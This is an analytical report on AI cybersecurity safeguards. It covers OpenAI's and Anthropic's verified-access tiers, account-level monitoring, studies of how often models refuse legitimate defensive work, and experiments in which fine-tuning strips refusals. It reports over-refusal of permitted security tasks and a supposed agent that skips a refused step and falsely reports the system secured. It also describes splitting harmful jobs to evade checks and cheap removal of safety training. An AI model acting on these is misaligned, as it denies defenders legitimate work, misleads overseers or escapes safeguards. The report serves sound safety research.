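According to the same page, OpenAI may temporarily check everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever the subject, after a large number of requests that look risky. A malware analyst's question about a spreadsheet could then take longer to answer because of malware requests sent earlier that day. New requests that look risky extend the period. OpenAI says that a notice does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

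Companies that build on OpenAI's API may temporarily lose access to the model, and must contact OpenAI's support team if they need it back before a seven-day period ends. One user's requests can cut off the whole company, but if the company labels each user with a separate identifier, OpenAI may block only that user.

An attacker can get past checks on single messages by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces, so OpenAI also reviews activity across an account. Automated systems, and sometimes people, look for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. OpenAI may then add monitoring, block requests more strictly, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or close the account. But a defender who spends all day studying exploits can produce the same pattern, and OpenAI accepts that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool".

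OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions that go beyond the user's instructions, such as deleting data without permission. If this interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and resume, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may interrupt long-running tasks and work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity, and that the safeguards will at first create more friction than the company wants in the long run.

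### Anthropic's three tiers

Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered verified security professionals three levels of access instead of one. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each level permits.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration tests, offensive tools, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
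| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A red team attacks its own organization, or a client's, to test the defences. Approval covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic says programmers do not need approval for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws.

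To get Defense Access, individuals such as bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also provide a recent contract, test report or client reference, with confidential details removed. A company's own red team must show that the company runs a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves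 each test in advance.

That confirmation is the part of the programme that comes closest to addressing the port-scan problem. The applicant must promise to obtain consent, but Claude still isn't shown the consent for a particular scan. The redacted contract from a small firm shows that the firm has had at least one real client, but it gives little information about the firm's next target.

Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, and applicants must list the activities they cannot complete with Red Team Access. Foreign infrastructure operators might reasonably hesitate to describe their weak points to an American agency, though most will not need this tier. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators.

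Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The ban on denial-of-service attacks is stricter than the usage policy, which allows them in authorized testing. A company that wants to test whether its website would survive such an attack can therefore comply with the policy and still be blocked in every tier.

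Approval also covers only internal work by default. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate permission for each service it sells, and its own staff must operate Claude and review the results before the client receives them. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. It does not yet accept products that would let customers prompt a model whose safeguards have been loosened.

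### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has had two tiers, Blue and Red, under the Daybreak name since August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Blue as the starting point for most defenders, giving them GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber safeguards, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Red adds specialist models that OpenAI has trained further for security research and to refuse less often.

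The benefits of each tier now depend heavily on the model. In late November 2026, OpenAI's help page on Daybreak listed these combinations:

| Models | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
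| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue access faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as any other customer. This significantly limits a programme meant to get the best models to defenders first.

Approved users still get the ordinary refusals at first. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for them, and in the Codex app they must also turn on a switch. Leaving the switch off by default limits the looser safeguards to the work that needs them. Some users who complain about refusals after approval may not have Daybreak turned on.

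OpenAI allows approved users to test someone else's systems if the owner has explicitly authorized it, but not to resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Individual members must use stronger account security, including a hardware security key since September 2026.

GPT-6 Cyber has the narrowest access. When OpenAI introduced it in November 2026, the company limited it to a small number of approved customers because of concern about attacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within the scope that researchers set.

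### OpenAI's August test

OpenAI's August announcement includes a test that helps separate the effect of a model's training from the effect of the checks around it. The company assembled requests involving advanced techniques such as chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining extra privileges, and measured how often each model completed them. It calls the result the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, a form of compliance rate.

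| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, but completion rose by only half a percentage point. The model still failed to complete 98% of the requests, so nearly all the refusals on this test came from its training. The safeguards made almost no difference because there were so few answers left to block.

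OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, which raised completion from 2.0% to 95.0%. Most of the rise probably came from greater willingness to do the tasks. Some may have come from greater ability, because OpenAI also trained the model to find flaws and write exploits, but other tests suggest that the two models have broadly similar skills. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one benchmark of exploit writing, while GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder one under the standard limit and on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

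GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 57.3%, so specialist training does not automatically remove most refusals. Security researchers had complained that the model kept declining their requests, and OpenAI presents its successor's higher score as a response.

System-level safeguards may still be useful for these requests, despite this result. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the safeguards, which shows what happens when they are removed and the model's own refusals remain. But it reported GPT-5.6-Cyber only in its Red configuration. Testing that model with the standard safeguards would show how much they can block on their own, and they might stop many of the answers that the model no longer refuses to give.

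The results also call for caution because OpenAI wrote the requests, ran the test and published the results when it introduced the model that scored best. The announcement does not give the number of requests. More importantly, OpenAI deliberately chose sensitive requests, so the 1.5% completion rate is very weak evidence of how often GPT-5.6 Sol refuses an ordinary defender.

The Astra system card includes tests of more routine security tasks, and there the system-level safeguards did most of the blocking:

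| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for testing defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue access, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have written most of the proofs of concept if the checks around it had not blocked them. Astra completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests in the August test with Blue access, again because of its own training.

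A provider can lift an outside check for an individual defender as soon as it approves their application. Changing what the model itself refuses requires training another model or building an adjustable boundary into the first one. Of OpenAI's two tiers in August, Blue mainly removed outside checks, while Red supplied a model with different training.

Astra completed 92% of the tasks with Blue in OpenAI's September test, but many defenders no longer have that access. By late November, Blue alone left Astra's standard safeguards in place. A researcher who joined Blue as an individual because of the September result would get a model that completed 2.4% of the tasks in the same test.

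GPT-5.6-Cyber is also direct evidence that further training can remove most of a leading model's refusals without destroying its skills. OpenAI had advantages that an outsider with a downloaded model would lack, including the original training methods and a large research staff. It did not say how much training the change took, so the result does not show how expensive removal is.

### The costs of verification

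Verification can lower *p*, the probability in the earlier inequality that a request comes from an attacker. When *p* is one in a hundred, a refusal does more good than harm only if the extra harm from helping an attacker is more than 99 times the benefit of helping a defender. If checks reduce *p* to one in ten thousand, that threshold rises to 9,999 times. This is a strong argument for verified access if the checks actually separate attackers from defenders and defenders can pass them.

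The most obvious drawback is delay. A two-day wait matters more during a break-in than before a planned project. Hugging Face's staff needed help while dealing with an attack in July 2026, and a team in that position would need to have applied beforehand. Anthropic says Red Team applications take longer than their two-week target because of high demand. The company gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers the rest of their application, which makes the delay less of a problem.

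Data retention is harder to resolve. Anthropic requires it for everyone in the programme, apart from organizations with an existing exemption, so that it can investigate misuse. But security work often involves unpatched flaws and clients' confidential files, so the retained records would also be valuable to an attacker who stole them. Some testing firms will have contracts that forbid them to share such material at all. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would help larger customers most.

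OpenAI handles data retention separately, so Daybreak approval neither grants nor rules out an arrangement in which the company stores no data. Under such an arrangement, OpenAI runs extra checks on individual API requests because it has less history to review later, so these customers may face more interruptions.

The requirements also favour people already established in the industry. A newly founded testing firm without a major credential cannot meet Anthropic's one-year rule for Red Team Access. A researcher who works alone cannot get the highest tiers from either company, however good their record. OpenAI also restricts access in places it considers high-risk, where defenders may face attacks too.

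O'Shei (2026) objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricted access gives big firms a head start and leaves independent open-source maintainers to deal with the flaws that automated tools find. These maintainers look after software that large companies depend on, but they do not have corporate security budgets. The concern about workload is well founded, because somebody has to check and repair each flaw. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system.

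The objection applies less well to basic access. Anthropic lets open-source maintainers apply for Defense Access, which covers checking whether a reported flaw is real, and individuals can also apply for Daybreak Blue. But maintainers cannot, on their own, get access to exploit development under Anthropic's programme, or to OpenAI's specialist models and its newest general models with fewer refusals. Large companies can therefore search for new flaws with better tools than individual maintainers can get.

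Loosening safeguards for a trusted group also makes that group's accounts more valuable to steal. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. An attacker with a stolen login could get fewer refusals without passing any identity checks, at least until monitoring detected the change in behaviour. The programmes therefore include hardware keys, short-lived credentials and limits on the number of users, even though these make joining more work. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic no longer accepts long-lived access keys for Defense Access and requires everyone, including individual researchers, to use a phishing-resistant login method.

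## How often legitimate security work is refused

Verified access is worth its drawbacks only if ordinary safeguards often block legitimate work. Good figures on this are scarce. The most direct evidence comes from a student competition and covers three models released in 2024. For 2026 models, the evidence is mainly companies' own statistics and users' complaints.

### The competition study

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems while professional testers attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a paper by researchers at Scale AI, analysed 2,390 exchanges in which students had asked AI models for help defending their systems. The models refused in 291 of them, or 12.2%.

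| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With stated authorization | 21.8% |
| Without stated authorization | 11.6% |

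The highest refusal rate was for one of the most clearly defensive tasks, system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. The researchers identified attack vocabulary with a list of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". They identified stated authorization by terms such as "authorized" and "blue team", the usual name for the defending side.

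The study's main strength is that people defending real systems under pressure wrote the requests. Its main weakness is that software counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list. The list included clear refusals such as "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious", so a complete answer that warned a student about a potentially malicious file would count as a refusal. These errors are most likely in subjects such as malware analysis, where the reported refusal rates are high.

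Three of the researchers checked the software by reading 200 responses. The software had labelled 100 of them as refusals, while the readers found 70, and the two agreed on 160, so the software wrongly counted 35 answers as refusals and missed 5 real ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* concludes that its published rates are upper bounds, but that does not follow for the overall rate, because the sample contained far more flagged responses than a typical 200 would. The software found refusals in half of the sample but in only 12.2% of the full set.

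If the same error rates hold for the full set, about 35% of the flagged responses were not refusals, which lowers the overall refusal rate by 4.3 percentage points. About 5% of the unflagged responses were refusals that the software missed, which raises the rate by 4.4 points. The overall rate would stay at about 12%, although five missed refusals are too few for a precise estimate. Comparisons between groups are less reliable, because wrongly flagged responses may be more common in some groups than in others.

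The researchers treat every refusal as a mistake because every request came from an approved competition. That is reasonable, but not every request was purely defensive. In one example, a student wanted a tool for a competition try-out that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The owner may well have agreed, but the model had no way to confirm this beyond what the student said.

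The difference between the models is also hard to interpret. The paper does not say whether every request went to all three, so some models may have received more sensitive requests than others. The study also does not separate a model's own refusals from blocks by outside checks. In OpenAI's 2026 tests of routine security tasks, most blocks came from outside checks. All three models are now old, so while the 12.2% figure is evidence that false refusals were common in one demanding setting, it is not an estimate of the rate for Claude Code or Codex today.

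### Whether attack words drive refusals

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) calls vocabulary the strongest signal in its data. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained one of 11 attack words. But the published percentages imply that only 118 of the 2,390 requests contained such a word and that the models refused 36 of them. The other 2,272 requests account for 255 refusals, or 88% of the total.

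If the models had refused those 118 requests at the lower rate of 11.2%, there would have been about 13 refusals instead of 36, and the overall rate would have fallen only from 12.2% to 11.2%. So even if the words caused the whole difference, they would explain about 8% of all refusals.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

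| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Type of task | 0.569 |
| Attack words and stated authorization | 0.572 |
| Which model received the request | 0.623 |
| Embedding of the whole request | 0.827 |
| Embedding and all the labels | 0.842 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. The classifier using embeddings did far better than the one using keywords, which was only slightly better than guessing. Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one.

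*Defensive Refusal Bias* concludes from this evidence that the models were not simply matching keywords, and suggests that they learned to avoid a broader region of meaning close to harmful requests. Campbell's summary instead attributes the refusals to "surface‑level lexical cues", which is a simpler explanation. The data fit the paper's explanation better, but they don't rule out a larger role for vocabulary, since embeddings also reflect word choice and the list of 11 words leaves out obvious candidates such as "malware" and "password".

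The researchers also did not test whether the words themselves cause refusals. An appendix describes rewriting refused requests to remove attack vocabulary, but the published instructions are to keep that vocabulary and remove only the signs of authorization. The comparison of 30.5% with 11.2% is therefore observational. Students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for more dangerous help than those who did not. The results for tasks and for vocabulary also overlap, because the word "exploit" could itself place a request in the vulnerability assessment category.

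The evidence on authorization is a little stronger. When the researchers removed the authorization wording from requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But only about 130 requests stated authorization, so that is roughly ten fewer refusals. Some of the drop could also come from asking a second time, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and the researchers do not report resending the original requests unchanged.

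In the paper, models refused 50% of requests that combined attack words with stated authorization, but this figure appears to rest on only ten requests. By contrast, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no lasting refusals in 400 runs across four models when the work was described as authorized. Stating authorization may have made some 2024 models more likely to refuse, but this is not a general rule.

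### Tests of false refusals

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) proposed a standard measure called the false refusal rate, the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. They wrote cybersecurity requests that might look malicious but were not, and compared the results with those for requests to help with attacks.

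Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline requests, but CodeLlama-70B, a coding model, refused 70%. It was also much better at refusing harmful requests than earlier CodeLlama models, and nearly as good as the best models of the time. A test that used only harmful requests would have shown this improvement but missed the over-refusal. Many of the other models refused most of the harmful requests and still answered most of the borderline ones, which shows that the over-refusal was avoidable.

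Much of the later testing has still focused on harmful requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts and excludes false refusals from its scope. Developers who choose models based on such tests have little reason to notice when a model refuses too much.

Newer results show that refusal rates vary widely between models, although the clearest of these results come from biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave identical research prompts to a range of models. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9% of them, while Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused 0.6%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be plainly legitimate. Llama 3.3 70B also refused the least of any model in the student competition.

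The refusal rate also depends heavily on what researchers count as a refusal. Across all the models in *RefusalBench*, clear refusals made up 30.2% of responses. Including partial answers and responses that did not address the prompt raises the figure to 47.3%. A defender who receives half of a detection script may consider that a refusal, but many tests would not count it as one.

OpenAI's September 2026 test is more relevant. In it, GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards completed very few proof-of-concept exploits. But OpenAI deliberately restricts that kind of work for ordinary users, so the test doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt a programmer fixing a login page.

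### What users reported in 2026

Complaints about Claude increased in April 2026, after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a new classifier. SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, described more than 30 complaints that month about blocks in Claude Code and other uses. Users said the classifier had flagged ordinary software development, computational biology and teaching materials on cybersecurity. The company behind the code editor Cursor told a customer in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* that the new filters were noticeably stricter than those of Opus 4.6 and that it was seeing many false positives on legitimate code.

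Claude Fable 5 drew similar complaints when Anthropic released it in June. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that the model was refusing customers' harmless questions. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), security specialist Matt Suiche said he was moved to the weaker Opus 4.8 just for asking for secure code. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had also rerouted his routine incident response and basic forensics work.

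Suiche thought the system was reacting to keywords. But users can see only which requests get through, and a classifier that had learned to flag security as a subject would produce much the same pattern. Lee's experience fits either explanation.

These reports are good evidence that the problem exists and affects experienced defenders, but they don't show how often it occurs. Thirty complaints could come from a problem that affects one user in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and people whose requests go through rarely write to say so. Complaints also tend to increase when a model is new and many people are trying it.

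Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get past. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the company restored access to the model on 1 July, after a suspension caused by US export controls, it also added a classifier against a newly reported jailbreak. The new classifier blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

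In a separate post, Anthropic sorted security work into four groups and described how the classifiers should treat each one.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
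| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, evading security software | Block |

By this standard, the blocks that Suiche and Lee described were errors, since secure coding and incident response belong to the first group. A block on an authorized penetration test is a false refusal to the tester, because Anthropic's usage policy permits the work, but the classifier has done what Anthropic intended. Better classifiers would not help this tester, who needs verified access. Graham Helton, a security practitioner, describes getting that access within days in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, after Claude Code had blocked his work. Anthropic says approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work.

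### What Anthropic's percentages mean

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is the closest published figure to a refusal rate for legitimate security work, but it also includes justified blocks and covers other subjects, such as biology. Because it is an average over all users, most of whom seldom ask about security, the rate for a malware analyst could be many times higher.

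An outside test shows how much the refusal rate depends on the mix of questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. That is nearly twice the ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions, even though taking an exam is clearly not an attack on a network. The comparison is only rough because one figure counts questions and the other counts sessions.

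Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from Anthropic now allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards often prevented. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to a weaker model.

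Anthropic did not publish the baseline for the 60% reduction. The 5% figure from launch can't be used as the baseline, because it covered every subject and predates the stricter July classifier. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", so blocked authorized penetration tests don't count. Anthropic also acknowledges there that Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5.

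### An example with invented numbers

An accurate classifier can still block far more defenders than attackers because attackers are a small share of users. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, so it blocks 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones.

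| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 legitimate requests | About 5,000 | About 994,900 |

Fewer than one in fifty of the blocked requests is malicious. If the provider cut its false positives by 60%, as Anthropic reports doing, it would still block about 2,000 legitimate requests along with 95 malicious ones. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

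Most of the wrong blocks will also affect people who work in security. Suppose that 10,000 of the legitimate requests concern security and that they account for 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong blocks. The classifier would then block 40% of legitimate security requests but only 0.1% of other legitimate requests. The provider could truthfully report an error rate of 0.5% even if defenders found the product nearly unusable.

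With these numbers, the classifier still does more good than harm if helping an attacker causes more than about 53 times as much harm as helping a legitimate user does good. A working exploit for widely used software could easily exceed that ratio, while an explanation of an old computer virus almost certainly would not.

A stricter classifier is harder to justify. Suppose it catches 99 of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Compared with the looser setting, it stops four more malicious requests and blocks about 5,000 more legitimate ones, or 1,250 for each additional malicious request stopped. The looser setting already caught most attackers, so the stricter one is worthwhile only if those four requests are dangerous enough to justify blocking that many legitimate ones.

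### Whether defenders bear more of the cost

*Defensive Refusal Bias* argues that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers. Attackers can turn to altered models that do not refuse, while many defenders have to use the tools their employers approve. Attackers can also usually wait a day and try something else, but a team responding to a break-in may not have time.

The researchers expect the difference to grow as defenders hand more work to autonomous agents. A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the task by hand, but an agent might skip the step and report that it has secured the system. The risk is plausible, but the study did not test it because it used only single exchanges between a student and a model.

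Many attackers use hosted models, so Campbell's further claim that attackers "face no equivalent constraints" is too strong. In a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes malicious operations that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic also argues that AI has greatly reduced the labour and tools an individual needs to mount a sophisticated attack. If so, a refusal can matter a good deal to people who could not do the work alone. They have to find another model and learn to run it, or develop a jailbreak, and some will give up or make mistakes that expose them.

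Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, but this is weak evidence that stricter safeguards deter attackers. Fable was available for only about nine weeks of the nine-month period, and the report can include only the misuse Anthropic detected.

Deterring less skilled attackers may also prevent less harm than their number suggests. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, and that the risk is often concentrated among highly capable groups. Those groups can find, adapt or build their own tools, so a refusal does little to stop them. Defenders, however, benefit from assistance with many small tasks. Linder and colleagues therefore propose that a refusal policy should consider how often legitimate users make a given request, as well as how much the answer would contribute to an attack and how much expertise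 it would replace.

By those criteria, refusing to help with system hardening is hard to justify. Legitimate users often ask for this help and attackers gain little from it, yet hardening requests had the highest refusal rate in the student competition.

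## Experiments in which fine-tuning removed refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's refusals in three situations. Some people train a model specifically to stop it refusing. Others train it for legitimate security work, and its refusals weaken as a side effect. Still others train it on data unrelated to security or harm, and it accidentally loses some of its refusals.

### The first experiments, in 2023

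In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) deliberately weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to weaken them substantially, and it cost less than $0.20. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

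The researchers then sent the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that received a 5.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, nearly all the drop in refusals came from the first ten examples. The later differences of a few points mean little on a test of this size. The training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so the models had become more willing to comply with harmful requests in general, rather than memorising particular answers. OpenAI's checks on training data did not stop the experiment. Qi and colleagues told the company about the results before publishing them.

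Soon afterwards, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to an open-weight model ten times as large. They spent less than $200 on producing the training examples and renting one graphics processor. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). Its scores rose from 62% to 63% on a general knowledge test and from 82% to 83% on a common-sense test, so the fine-tuning had not noticeably damaged the model.

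Both experiments are now old, and both used broad collections of harmful requests, with hacking or malware as one of several categories. Their safety scores also measure a model's willingness to comply more than its ability to carry out the requests.

### How TamperBench tested newer models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The models had 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models and others could follow instructions. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that earlier researchers had modified to make their safeguards harder to remove.

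The team used nine methods to alter each model. Six trained it on harmful examples, two trained it on harmless ones, and one changed its activations as it ran without changing its weights. Because a single failed attempt may only reflect poor settings, the team made 40 attempts for each combination of model and method, or about 7,500 in all. It then reported the most harmful result among the attempts that left the model's general ability largely intact.

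The team measured safety with StrongREJECT, which uses another language model to rate each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the model complied and on how specific and convincing its answer was. This improves on counting refusals because a vague or muddled answer scores lower than a detailed one. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and StrongREJECT does not run any code.

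The team measured retained ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. When the team dropped this condition and looked only for the most harmful answers, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to everything, but it has lost much of the knowledge that would make its help dangerous.

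Even with the condition in place, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one method. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90 in their worst cases. The six harmful training methods each averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across all the models, so the result did not depend on one unusually effective method.

### Which models held up better

The differences between models were mostly small, and some had little to do with resistance to tampering. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, where a lower score suggests a safer model. The two refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%, and the small model scored lower mainly because its answers were less specific and less convincing.

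Instruction and safety training had opposite effects in the Qwen and Llama families. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-4B was less harmful than its base version, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.84, partly because it still refused a little more often. The instruction-following Llama models generally ended up more harmful than their base versions. At 8 billion parameters, the two Llama versions refused equally often, but the instruction-following one gave slightly better answers when it complied, since learning to be useful also makes a model more useful for harmful requests.

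A model's starting score also matters. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, one of the highest scores, but it had scored 0.64 before any tampering, so there were fewer refusals to remove.

One of the modified Llama models resisted tampering most clearly. It still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the ordinary version. However, it scored only 18% on the knowledge test before the tampering, while the ordinary version scored about 45%, so few people would choose it for real work. Some of the gap arose because it often failed to answer with a letter as instructed, but it also got more questions wrong.

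The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls the 21 models "leading". They were popular, but the main comparison included only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the largest open models are hundreds of times bigger. Saad Hossain, who led the study, concludes more carefully in the same statement that current defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model will stay safe once others can modify it, and the results support this well.

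Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller tests on two larger models. After the same kind of harmful training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and a related 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.83. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that size protects a model.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, looked at size more directly, with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They estimated how dangerous each model was by multiplying two measurements:

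effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects

The "safety gap" is the difference between this figure before and after someone removes the safeguards, and it widened as the models grew. In a hypothetical example, if training raises compliance from 5% to 90%, the gap is 0.34 for a model that answers 40% of the questions correctly and about 0.60 for one that answers 70% correctly. The gap can therefore be wider for a larger model because it knows more, even if its refusals are no easier to remove. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is also a weak guide to whether a model can carry out an attack.

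These results may not fully apply to coding models, because TamperBench used general harmful requests and general-purpose models. When a model's knowledge score fell by 10% or more, its coding score usually did too, but a model could keep its general knowledge and still write worse code. Tian and colleagues' 2026 study is more direct evidence on that point because it tests code models themselves.

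### Training a model for security work

A security company might fine-tune an open model to add knowledge of malware and vulnerabilities, without intending to make it unsafe. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) examined the effects of such training by fine-tuning seven open-weight models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses, then testing each model's knowledge and safety.

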